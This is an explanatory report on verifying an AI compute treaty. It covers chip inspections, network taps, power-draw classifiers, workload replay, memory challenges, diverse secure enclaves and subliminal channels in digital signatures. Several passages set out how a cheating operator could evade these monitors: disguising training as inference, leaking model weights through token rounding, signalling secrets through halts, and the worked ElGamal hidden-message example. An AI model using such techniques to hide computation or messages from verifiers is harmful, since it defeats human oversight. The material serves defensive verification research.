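Shavit's inspectors look for traces of a forbidden training run as well as for tampering. At random moments, each chip's firmware records a hash of the model weights in its memory. If inspectors later select that chip, the owner has to show a declared training run that would have produced those weights. A chip that took part in a forbidden run gives no evidence if it recorded nothing during that run. If a chip records a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one in 30 days.

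Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to find a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90 per cent chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. At the strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors.

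These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit. A run's recordings look the same as those of a legal run until it passes the limit, so inspectors need recordings from after that point.

Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's attestation, but expected most such attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. That is harder to assume now, at least for the processors that control the chips, because neither DDRop nor the recent software attacks damage those processors.

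Later proposals rely less on the inspected chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Baker and colleagues also suspect the company that designed the chip, so they consider stripping and scanning samples. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, still expect inspectors to need activity logs from the chips to detect unauthorised training.

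MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. It compares this with American slaughterhouses, which are not allowed to operate without a government inspector present. The sample sizes support MIRI's choice for a threshold as low as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, since keeping people at the site may be easier than opening a fifth of all servers to find 13.

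### Three inspections or seven?

A host may refuse to allow as many visits as the calculation requires. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory.

According to TIME's chronology of the talks, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union countered with three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the next year, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three.

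In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy that the talks had reached an impasse and suggested a way for both sides to keep their inspection numbers. The United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union and ask for two more in the Kurile Islands alone, where about 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred and there were no important military installations. Wiesner also proposed pooling the visits over five years, with a ceiling for each year, so that inspectors could make more visits when they had more reason to.

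Neither idea settled the dispute. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that AI negotiators will face the same choice because inspections can enable espionage as well as provide assurance.

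Suppose inspectors visit the example site on random dates and open 50 servers each time, and the state's 13 altered servers are detectable only during the 116 days of the forbidden run. Three visits a year would give about a 34 per cent chance of catching the state, and seven would give about 63 per cent. Only the seven-visit schedule would exceed the 50 per cent needed to deter a state that, if caught, would lose twice what it hoped to gain.

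If ten such sites shared the quota, the chances would fall to about 4 and 9 per cent. Wiesner's approach suggests a way to bargain, since a host that objects mainly to the number of visits might let inspectors open more servers during each one. At a single site, opening 256 servers on each of three visits would give inspectors about a 66 per cent chance of catching the state, slightly better than opening 50 on each of seven visits.

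## What evidence can check a chip's report without trusting the chip?

Between inspections, a verifier depends on remote evidence such as attestation reports, but an owner who has broken the enclaves controls what those reports contain. The verifier can compare them with evidence from outside the chip, such as the traffic on its network cables, the current it draws, the time it takes to answer a question, and what the people around it know.

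The most detailed plan uses network traffic as evidence. In an April 2026 paper on fingerprinting cluster traffic, Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Cankaya's working draft for MIRI adds a procedure for checking those hashes afterwards.

### One request, from capture to verdict

The text an AI service receives and sends has to cross a cable. In Cankaya's plan, a group of a few hundred accelerators has a single monitored link to the outside world.

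1. The question arrives as light in an optical fibre. A splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the signal to a device called a network tap.
2. The answer leaves over the same link, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tap does not interpret any of this. It collects the packets of data in groups of, say, 150 and computes a hash of each group.
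3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, which stores them with their time of arrival. The prover receives a copy and can confirm that nothing else left the building.
4. The prover keeps the traffic itself, along with an index of what lies behind each hash. If this customer's answer has 120 tokens, the next customer's has 70, and each packet carries one token, a single hash covers the whole of one answer and the first 30 tokens of the other.
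5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks that hash at random. The prover must bring the matching traffic to an isolated room on its own site, with details of the model and settings that produced it.
6. Computers in the room hash the traffic again and compare the result with the verifier's copy. They then run the declared model on the customer's question. The machine that does this receives the question but not the recorded answer, so it cannot simply copy the answer.
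7. If the answers match, software checks the work against the treaty's rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list. Each side has its own computers in the room, and they must all agree before a verdict leaves it. If nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only that this hash passed.

The procedure does not use attestation. An owner who ran a forbidden model and forged a report for an approved one would have to hand over outputs that the approved model does not produce. The hashes also commit the owner to its past traffic, so a verifier that learns an attestation key was stolen can check what the machines were doing before the theft was discovered.

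A check can fail in three ways. The prover fails outright if it cannot produce the traffic or produces traffic with the wrong hash. If rerunning the model gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and someone has to investigate. The same applies if the computers in the room disagree, in which case they release no verdict.

Storing the traffic is affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 H100-generation GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The real figure should be much lower, because they assume that every token travels in its own 200 bytes of formatting.

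A tap on the outside link makes it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it does not detect the training directly. To observe the training itself, the verifier would need taps on the much faster links between servers, and nobody has yet shown that these are practical on a large scale.

The prover might also smuggle a model out inside ordinary answers. Tiny rounding differences can change which word a model picks, so a verifier that tolerates them leaves room for a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. If the example site's 10,000 GPUs all served customers at full speed, they could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 46 days. With 200,000 GPUs it would take less than three days. Data could also leave through radio signals or power lines, and the verifier would have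 to block or monitor those routes separately.

Stock exchanges and armed forces already use network taps. Deutsche Börse has 60 devices that copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But in April 2026, the version designed for treaty verification existed only on paper and as a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits.

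### Replaying the work

Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya argues that the prover can make exact replay possible by recording the chip type, the model's weights, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion parameters, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding. If this also works for the largest models, it would close most of the gap that hidden messages could use, and the isolated room would not need the prover's type of chip.

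The number of replays needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the site. In the running example, a state diverts 1 per cent of a site's computing. If it covers this with false records of approved work, replaying 300 records at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If it declares the diverted machines idle, replays cannot detect the diversion because there is no record to replay.

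Training is harder to check than inference, the running of a finished model. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover save copies of the model during training, so that the verifier can rerun the stretch between two of them. They list several ways the prover could cheat. It could hide finished weights in the data and use a "training" program that merely copies them in. It could join pieces of different training runs, and random checks would probably miss the few joins. It could also report the same calculation twice and use the freed time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest a defence against each trick, but researchers have tested the defences only on a limited scale.

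A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the isolated room. It proves mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything about the secret data in it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, three GPUs could prove about 320 such samples a day. Cankaya expects a model a hundred times larger to take about ten times as long. Nobody has yet built exact rounding into these proofs.

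### Power and cooling

Power readings can expose a machine that its owner falsely declares idle. A clamp around a GPU's supply cable measures the current without relying on anything the GPU reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one on an NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

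The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth makes small updates to part of a model between long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

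Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording only permitted work so that the monitor would flag anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This method depends on a reference recording that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, a 5 per cent share was enough to make the monitor miss the best-disguised run completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier therefore has to supervise the reference recording and run its own disguised training to test the monitor. Kimpson used one GPU and a very small model, and did not tune the disguises to defeat the monitor.

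Putting a clamp on every GPU would take 10,000 clamps at the example site. A single meter for the building may be enough to detect a large training run, because the run's chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. The best disguise evaded detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations but only 13 per cent of day-long ones, and it required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

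These results do not carry over to a small diversion. The simulated run uses 90 per cent of the power that goes to AI work. The simulation also treats four small training runs, each using slightly more than 1 per cent, as harmless background. A state that trained on 100 of the site's 10,000 accelerators would look like one of these background runs.

Power might also limit how much hidden work is possible, since every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, the voltage and other things that the prover controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit from this:

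hidden operations ≤ (D × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + S) / r<sub>hidden</sub>

Here D is the number of declared operations, and r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use. S is the uncertainty in the energy used by fans, idle chips and other overheads, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use. If a declared operation could use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy and a hidden one uses 0.8, the prover can fit in one hidden operation for every two declared ones, even if S is zero. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

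On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, power data alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a worst case, but the researchers ran a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. With every extra restriction they considered, including reruns of the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. At the example site, that would still allow hidden work equal to 590 accelerators, enough to pass the strict treaty threshold in about 20 days.

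Cooling data can be used to check the electricity meter. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so the flow and temperature of the cooling water give a second estimate of the power. A large mismatch could reveal a cable that bypasses the meter, but heat is no better than electricity for estimating how many operations the chips performed.

### Memory and location

A laptop with a stolen key can sign reports as if it were a GPU, but it still lacks the GPU's memory. To test for that memory, the verifier can fill a server's memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. Random data cannot be compressed, so a server that answers every request in time has no room for a hidden model. Filling the memory also erases whatever it held before.

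A cheating prover would keep the random data elsewhere and fetch each piece on request. Cankaya estimates that a server takes about 0.1 microseconds to read its own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. Even a very fast solid-state drive takes at least 3 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, timing varies randomly by about 0.1 microseconds, so the delay should be noticeable. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. The check also interrupts work, because filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their drives takes hours.

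*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a lighter test. The verifier places a block of data in the GPU's memory, then at random moments sends numbers for a calculation that needs the block. The GPU can continue its normal work during the test, but the test covers only the memory that the block occupies.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested several methods of full erasure on small internet-connected devices, which are much simpler than AI servers. The methods worked, though slow devices needed several seconds and no method was best in every setting. An AI server has far more memory to fill and faster neighbouring machines that could help it cheat.

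Delay can also show roughly where a machine is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the question must come from within 100 kilometres. The prover can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster. This check would detect a chip moved to another continent but not one moved to the next town.

Network engineers routinely measure such delays, so the check is easy to set up. But it locates the device that holds the key, which may be a laptop instead of the chip. Adding a memory challenge would force the prover to leave behind a machine with as much fast memory as the missing chip.

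### Intelligence and staff

Taps, meters and memory challenges work only at sites the verifier knows about. Satellites can help find hidden sites, especially with infrared cameras that detect waste heat. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like an ordinary factory. They note that hiding a site can create other evidence. For instance, few companies have built underwater data centres, and their employees might report the project. Satellites would not detect a hundred accelerators, though, because they would fit in two racks.

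Intelligence agencies can also recruit informants and intercept messages, whether or not the prover cooperates. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But a third country may find such evidence hard to check.

A cheating state also has to trust its own staff not to report it. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have noticed if a declaration did not match their work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover regularly send employees to an office controlled by the verifier, where they can privately compare the declarations with what they know. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the prover could not tell from a visit's length who had reported something.

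Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it would help less if only a handful of people knew about the violation. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who work on each model, and so the number who might report a violation.

### When two signals count as one

A second signal adds little if the same trick defeats both. NVIDIA's GPUs report their own power use, for example, and Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to detect training with an average accuracy of 98 per cent across twenty ways of disguising it. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software delivers the readings, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones from an approved task. An external meter that sends its readings through a server the prover has broken has the same problem, unless it signs them with its own key.

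Two signals should come from equipment made by different suppliers and operated by different parties, and their readings should reach the verifier by separate routes. The signals should also depend on different physical principles, so that a disguise that works on one is unlikely to work on the other. The table compares five signals with a GPU's attestation report.

| Signal | Supplier | Data path | Operator | Physical principle |
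|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own power readings | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| The prover's electricity meter for the building | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| The verifier's clamp on the supply cable, with its own data line | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| The verifier's network tap | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Replay in the isolated room, on the same type of GPU | Same | Different | Different | Same |

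Replay on the same type of GPU scores poorly because, like attestation, it depends on the chip's circuits working as the manufacturer claims. Running the work on another company's chips would fix this, and the results would be comparable if those chips reproduced the original rounding exactly.

The extra signals must also be independent of each other. Cankaya suggests that the network tap could also send the memory challenges. That would save money, but a flaw in the tap could then defeat both checks.

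Signals can also share an assumption even if they share no equipment. Kimpson and colleagues derived their power limit on the assumption that the declared work really ran, which the verifier has to establish by replay or some other method. A prover that can fool the replay can therefore also hide more than 5.9 per cent from the power meter.

### The six-layer proposal

Baker and colleagues organised most of these methods into six layers in 2025, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself if states implement it fully, so the others provide backup.

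| Layer | Does it need a secure AI chip? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Yes | Fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Power and other physical sensors, combined with replay | No | Measurements leave a wide margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
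| Interviews with staff | No | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | No | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Five of the six layers could therefore keep working after a break in the AI chips' enclaves. The taps, the sensors and the computers that analyse their data still need secure electronics of their own. Baker and colleagues expect this to be easier than securing an AI chip, because designers can keep the devices simple, give up speed for security, and buy from suppliers that the verifier trusts. But if the taps and sensors sent their data to the same computers, a single break in those computers could disable both layers.

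Baker and colleagues thought that the three layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the three technical layers until research had advanced. They also consider taps and sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. An agreement with a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations can tolerate very little undeclared computing.

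## Do independently designed security systems fail separately?

A state may also be able to break the taps, meters and replay computers that check a chip's report. One defence is to give the same job to several differently designed systems, so that an attacker needs a separate attack for each. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three systems in a given year. The chance of breaking all three is 0.1 per cent if the breaks are independent, but 10 per cent if one attack works on all of them.

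Running every AI workload on three makes of chip would triple the hardware needed, so the approach suits smaller jobs, such as guarding a decryption key or replaying a sample of the declared work.

### Honest results and kept secrets

To guard against false results, the parties can run the same calculation on three systems and accept the answer only if all three match. An attacker then has to break all three and make them give the same false answer. But a single faulty or sabotaged system can block every result. If two matching answers are enough, one faulty system can't block the result, but an attacker needs to break only two systems.

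Comparing answers from three systems makes secrets harder to keep, because each system needs its own copy of the data and an attacker can read it by breaking whichever system is weakest. If each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being broken in a year, the chance that at least one is broken is 27 per cent.

The parties can protect a secret by splitting it among three systems. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. They pick two digits at random, say 4 and 8, then choose a third, 5, so that the total (17) ends in 7. Each system stores one digit. A thief with two of the digits learns nothing, because the missing one could be anything. However, if any system loses its digit, the parties can't recover the secret. Other schemes can rebuild the secret from any two of the three parts, but then a thief also needs only two.

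| Arrangement | Systems to break for a false result | Systems to break to read the secret | Failures that stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three full copies, all must agree | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Three full copies, any two must agree | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Secret split, all three parts needed | Does not apply | 3 | 1 |
| Secret split, any two parts enough | Does not apply | 2 | 2 |

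### Signal's three clouds

The messaging app Signal encrypts its users' data with keys that the company does not hold, so people who lose their phones need a backup of their key that Signal cannot read. A short PIN protects the backup, and an enclave limits the number of guesses because anyone who could try every PIN would recover the key. Signal's earlier systems relied on one type of enclave, and an attacker who broke it could have recovered many users' keys.

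*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, SVR3. It splits each user's secret across Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves in Google's, and Amazon's own Nitro enclaves. A thief has to break all three to get the key, but the user also needs all three to recover it. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes about a third of a second. By July 2024, Signal had released an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the full system.

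The design favours secrecy over availability. Signal says in its documentation that it would "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid leaking one. Signal can accept this risk because phones normally keep their own copy of the secret, so a failed cluster harms only people who lose their phones before making a new backup. A verifier that lost the only key to its evidence would have no such fallback.

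Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find flaws in all three enclaves before Signal notices one and replaces the affected machines. Using three clouds makes this assumption more plausible, because each cloud company can physically tamper only with its own servers. A prover that housed all three types of enclave in its own building could tamper with all of them. The companies are also all American, so China would have little reason to treat them as independent.

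Signal's program also runs in all three systems, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. In the test system that Connell and colleagues used to measure costs, Amazon's Nitro enclaves ran on rented servers with Intel processors. Nitro does not use SGX to isolate its enclaves, so an attack on SGX would not automatically work on Nitro, but a deeper flaw in Intel's processors might affect both.

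### TeeDAO's committees

SVR3 uses a fixed set of three enclave types. In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a service whose members can change as researchers find flaws and vendors fix them. A committee of machines with enclaves from Intel and from Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker, stores secrets and votes on its own membership, so there is no administrator whose password an attacker could steal. The committee tolerates t broken or faulty members out of 3t + 1, such as one out of four or two out of seven.

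The formula comes from the voting rule. In a committee of four, one member may stay silent, so three votes must be enough to make a decision. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is dishonest. Two contradictory decisions could therefore both pass only if an honest member voted for both, which it would not do.

The committee splits each secret so that any t + 1 members can rebuild it. With four members, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member holds one point on the line. If the secret is 5 and the line is y = 5 + 2x, the members hold 7, 9, 11 and 13. Two points determine the line, while one point reveals nothing about where it crosses the axis. (The real system does this with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock.)

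A patient attacker could break one member this year and another next year, then combine their shares. To prevent this, the committee regularly refreshes the shares by adding a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 3x. The sum is y = 5 + 5x, so the members now hold 10, 15, 20 and 25, and the secret is still 5. An attacker who combined the first member's old share, 7, with the second member's new one, 15, would get a line that crosses the y-axis at −1 instead of 5.

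The committee also expels members. Each enclave regularly downloads the vendors' lists of revoked firmware and processors, and any member can submit evidence that another is on a list or has signed contradictory messages. The members check the evidence and vote, then give new shares to those who remain. A repaired machine can apply to rejoin with a new share.

Xu and colleagues measured how the mixture affects performance. Seven Intel TDX machines stored 33,500 small secrets a second, while a mixed committee of seven stored 20,700, 38 per cent fewer. With 1,000 secrets in storage, changing the mixed committee's membership took 5.5 seconds and restoring a member took 2.6.

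The committee can also calculate on shares without bringing the data together, a method called multi-party computation. Using enclaves made this less than 10 per cent slower for most tasks, and at most 18 per cent slower, than ordinary multi-party computation, which is already much slower than normal computing. The machines were all so close together that a message and its reply took less than a tenth of a millisecond, whereas a round trip between Washington and Beijing would take more than 100 milliseconds.

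A more basic problem is that the test committees had too many machines of one design. The committee of four tolerates one broken member, but it had two Intel TDX machines, along with one Intel SGX machine and one Hygon machine. A single attack on TDX would have broken both TDX members. The committee of seven tolerates two broken members and had three TDX machines. A committee of 3t + 1 members tolerates t broken ones, so to survive the loss of any one design, it can include at most t machines of each design. Three designs can then supply only 3t members, so a committee needs at least four designs that fail separately.

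Expulsion also depends on the vendors. TeeDAO would have kept the machine that TEE.fail broke, because Intel still rated it as up to date. Refreshing the shares would not help either while the attacker still had access to the enclave, because the attacker could read each new share as it arrived.

### Where different designs share a weakness

TeeDAO's security depends on the assumption that flaws in different enclave designs are uncorrelated. Past software attacks give this assumption some support. Xu and colleagues note that many attacks on Intel's SGX exploited the way processors guess at upcoming instructions, while attacks on AMD's enclaves exploited weaknesses in memory encryption. The recent attacks on AMD's interconnect fit this pattern because each depends on details of AMD's design.

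The same physical attack can work against independently designed systems. De Meulemeester and colleagues used one device, DDRop, against both Intel and AMD. It corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then suppresses the module's error signal so that the processor does not detect the failure. This works on both companies' servers because they use the same memory standard, DDR5, and neither checks that data are fresh. A prover with one kind of device and skill could therefore tamper with protected machines from either company, although the researchers forged reports only on Intel's.

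Switching to a newer design may not help for long. Phala, which runs a network of enclaves, shut down its SGX machines after the WireTap attack on server memory and moved to Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's enclaves. It described TDX, which runs on DDR5 servers, as hardened against physical attacks on the memory connection, but TEE.fail and DDRop have both since defeated TDX on such servers. NVIDIA's enclaves are not an independent alternative, because attesting its GPUs depends on the CPU's enclave.

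A committee that includes both Hygon's and AMD's chips may have the same problem. Hygon based its first processors on a design it licensed from AMD, so an attack on one company's enclaves could be a useful starting point for an attack on the other's.

Some designers instead rely on the operator's honesty as the second safeguard. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe a Google system that analyses data from people's phones inside enclaves. They argue that the data stay private as long as either the enclave works or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. They exclude physical attacks and enclave flaws from the first version's threat model and leave multi-party computation as a future defence. Under a treaty, the operator is the suspect, so the enclave would be the only safeguard left.

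Even teams that never communicate can make the same mistakes. In a classic experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

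Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even when they were at different universities.

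The experiment used student software rather than commercial processors, so its numbers do not transfer to enclaves. The mechanism probably does transfer, since every maker of server enclaves has to protect a very large memory without slowing it much, and Intel and AMD both gave up freshness to do so. Attackers also have an advantage over random testing because they can search for inputs on which several systems fail.

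### A processor from each side

Cankaya relies on opposed interests to keep the systems separate. In the MIRI draft's isolated room for replaying work, each state's own small processor runs the same check on the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless the outputs match.

If the prover's processor falsely reports that a forbidden workload passed, the verifier's processor reports a failure, the outputs differ, and the parties investigate. If the verifier's processor includes part of the prover's model in its output, the outputs also differ, because the prover's processor has produced only a verdict, and nothing is sent out. Neither state has to trust the other's chip, or any chip that both use.

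The draft recommends adding a third processor from a neutral party and building all three from different supply chains with as little shared code as possible. All three must agree before the system releases a result. The third processor makes it harder to falsify a result and may show which of the other two disagrees with the majority, but it is also another machine that can halt the process.

Each state can keep its processor simple by giving the heavy calculation to a fast, untrusted AI chip and using the processor only to compare the results. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small guard checks a large processor's work before anything leaves the machine. The guard's circuit description is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough to check with mathematical tools. Engineers have also long compared outputs in aircraft and spacecraft, though mainly to catch faults rather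 than attacks.

Evidence for diversity itself is weaker. SAFER PATH, another design that Cankaya cites, is meant to spread work across physically different processors that may contain back doors, but its prototype used 30 identical processor cores on a single chip.

Comparing outputs also has weaknesses of its own. The verifier's processor receives a full copy of the prover's data, so the prover's secrets are safe only if they cannot get out of the room. Even when the processor sends a correct verdict, it can hide a message in the verdict's exact timing. Cankaya would therefore have the prover's equipment receive each verdict and forward it at a time the equipment chooses. A copy would go back to the verifier's processor to show that the prover had not altered the verdict.

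The verifier has a different worry because its processor sits inside the prover's data centre. If the prover could tamper with that processor unobserved, the prover could make both processors report the same false pass. The room housing the equipment therefore needs constant guarding, although it may hold only three racks.

A halt can also carry information. If the verifier's processor has read a secret key, it can give a wrong verdict, causing a halt, when the key's first binary digit (bit) is 1, and the right verdict when it is 0. An observer who sees only whether a result came out then learns that bit. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, after which the parties would investigate.

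The limit on tolerated faults has to be strict, because a processor can leak more than one bit per fault through its choice of which check to spoil. Suppose the parties tolerate 10 faults in 10,000 checks. A processor that retains the secret from one check to the next can encode about 111 bits in its choice of which 10 to spoil. That is too little to leak a model, but it is most of a 128-bit encryption key. Erasing the processor's memory after each check would make this harder.

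The prover can also abuse halts. If a check is about to expose a forbidden workload, the prover's processor can block the verdict by giving a conflicting answer. A halt therefore cannot count as a pass, and the treaty needs a procedure for repeating the check.

### What has to differ

Buying processors from two brands is a weak form of diversity. AMD and NVIDIA both have their most advanced chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, so someone who could alter chips in its factories might be able to tamper with both. Even processors from different factories may run the same firmware library or monitoring program. Programs written by separate teams from one specification will all share any error in it. The parties should therefore have people who wrote none of the programs try to break both the specification and the finished systems.

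The physical principle behind each system matters most when the attacker owns the building. Pairing an Intel or AMD enclave with a small processor that keeps all its data on the chip would force the prover to find another kind of attack besides DDRop. Pairing the enclave with the verifier's clamp on a power cable would make the two systems even more independent.

A chipmaker's nationality also matters, because its government may be able to give it orders. In a committee of four like TeeDAO's, two members can rebuild a secret. If American companies supplied two of the machines and Chinese companies the other two, either government might be able to read everything without breaking an enclave. No country could safely supply more than t of the 3t + 1 members, so the committee would need machines from at least four countries that would not collude. Comparing outputs needs only two countries, as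 long as each can build one small processor that it trusts and keep the other country from touching it.

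## How can rival states both trust the same monitoring device?

A verifier's network tap has to sit in the prover's building and read the prover's traffic. The prover could open or replace the tap, so the verifier needs to know that the readings are genuine. The prover also needs to know that the tap, which the verifier built, sends out only what the two sides agreed to.

If the tap encrypted its readings with a key that the prover lacked, the prover would find them very hard to forge. But the prover would also have to let messages it couldn't read leave its data centre. American weapons scientists faced this conflict decades ago, while working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

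### Readings the host can check but not forge

A country can monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests by putting seismic stations in the other country. Arms-control specialists call the country where the stations are located the host, and the country that relies on their data the monitor or inspector. The host corresponds to the prover, and the monitor to the verifier.

Gustavus Simmons worked on monitoring systems at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) describes a method called authentication without secrecy. Suppose each reading is a 48-bit number. The station adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits as one block. The monitor decrypts the block and accepts the reading only if the 16 zeros are there. Changing any part of the encrypted block scrambles the entire decrypted block, so a forger's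 guess has one chance in 65,536 of being accepted.

The host must also be able to read the message. In ordinary encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so the monitor has to decide when to give the host the key. The host could forge readings if it had the key in advance, but if it gets the key afterwards, it has to release each message before it can check for anything extra. Simmons thought this might be an unacceptable risk if the message was very long.

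Public-key cryptography seemed to solve the problem. The station encrypts each message with a secret key, and anyone can decrypt it with a separate public key. The host can now read every message before passing it on, but cannot forge one. A digital signature gives the same assurance.

### A signature that carries a hidden message

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. As Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels*, these signatures could also carry hidden data, through what he named a subliminal channel.

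In the simplest version, the device has two secret keys instead of one. Each key encrypts the same reading into a different block, but the public key decrypts both blocks to that reading, so the host finds the reading it expected. The device uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The monitor, who knows both secret keys, encrypts the reading with each and sees which result matches the block it received. Every message therefore carries one hidden bit.

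Many signature schemes don't even need a second key, because they allow several valid signatures for the same message. In a scheme invented by Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a new random number for each signature. A dishonest device can use its hidden message as that number. Here is an example with very small numbers, whereas real ones have hundreds of digits:

1. Everyone knows the prime number 11 and the base 2. The device's secret key is 8. Its public key is the remainder when 2<sup>8</sup> (256) is divided by 11, which is 3.
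2. The reading is 5, and the device wants to smuggle out the number 9. The first half of the signature is the remainder when 2<sup>9</sup> (512) is divided by 11, which is 6.
3. For the second half, the device multiplies its secret key by the first half (8 × 6 = 48) and looks for a digit y such that 48 + 9y ends in 5, the reading. The answer is 3, because 48 + 27 = 75. The signature is (6, 3).
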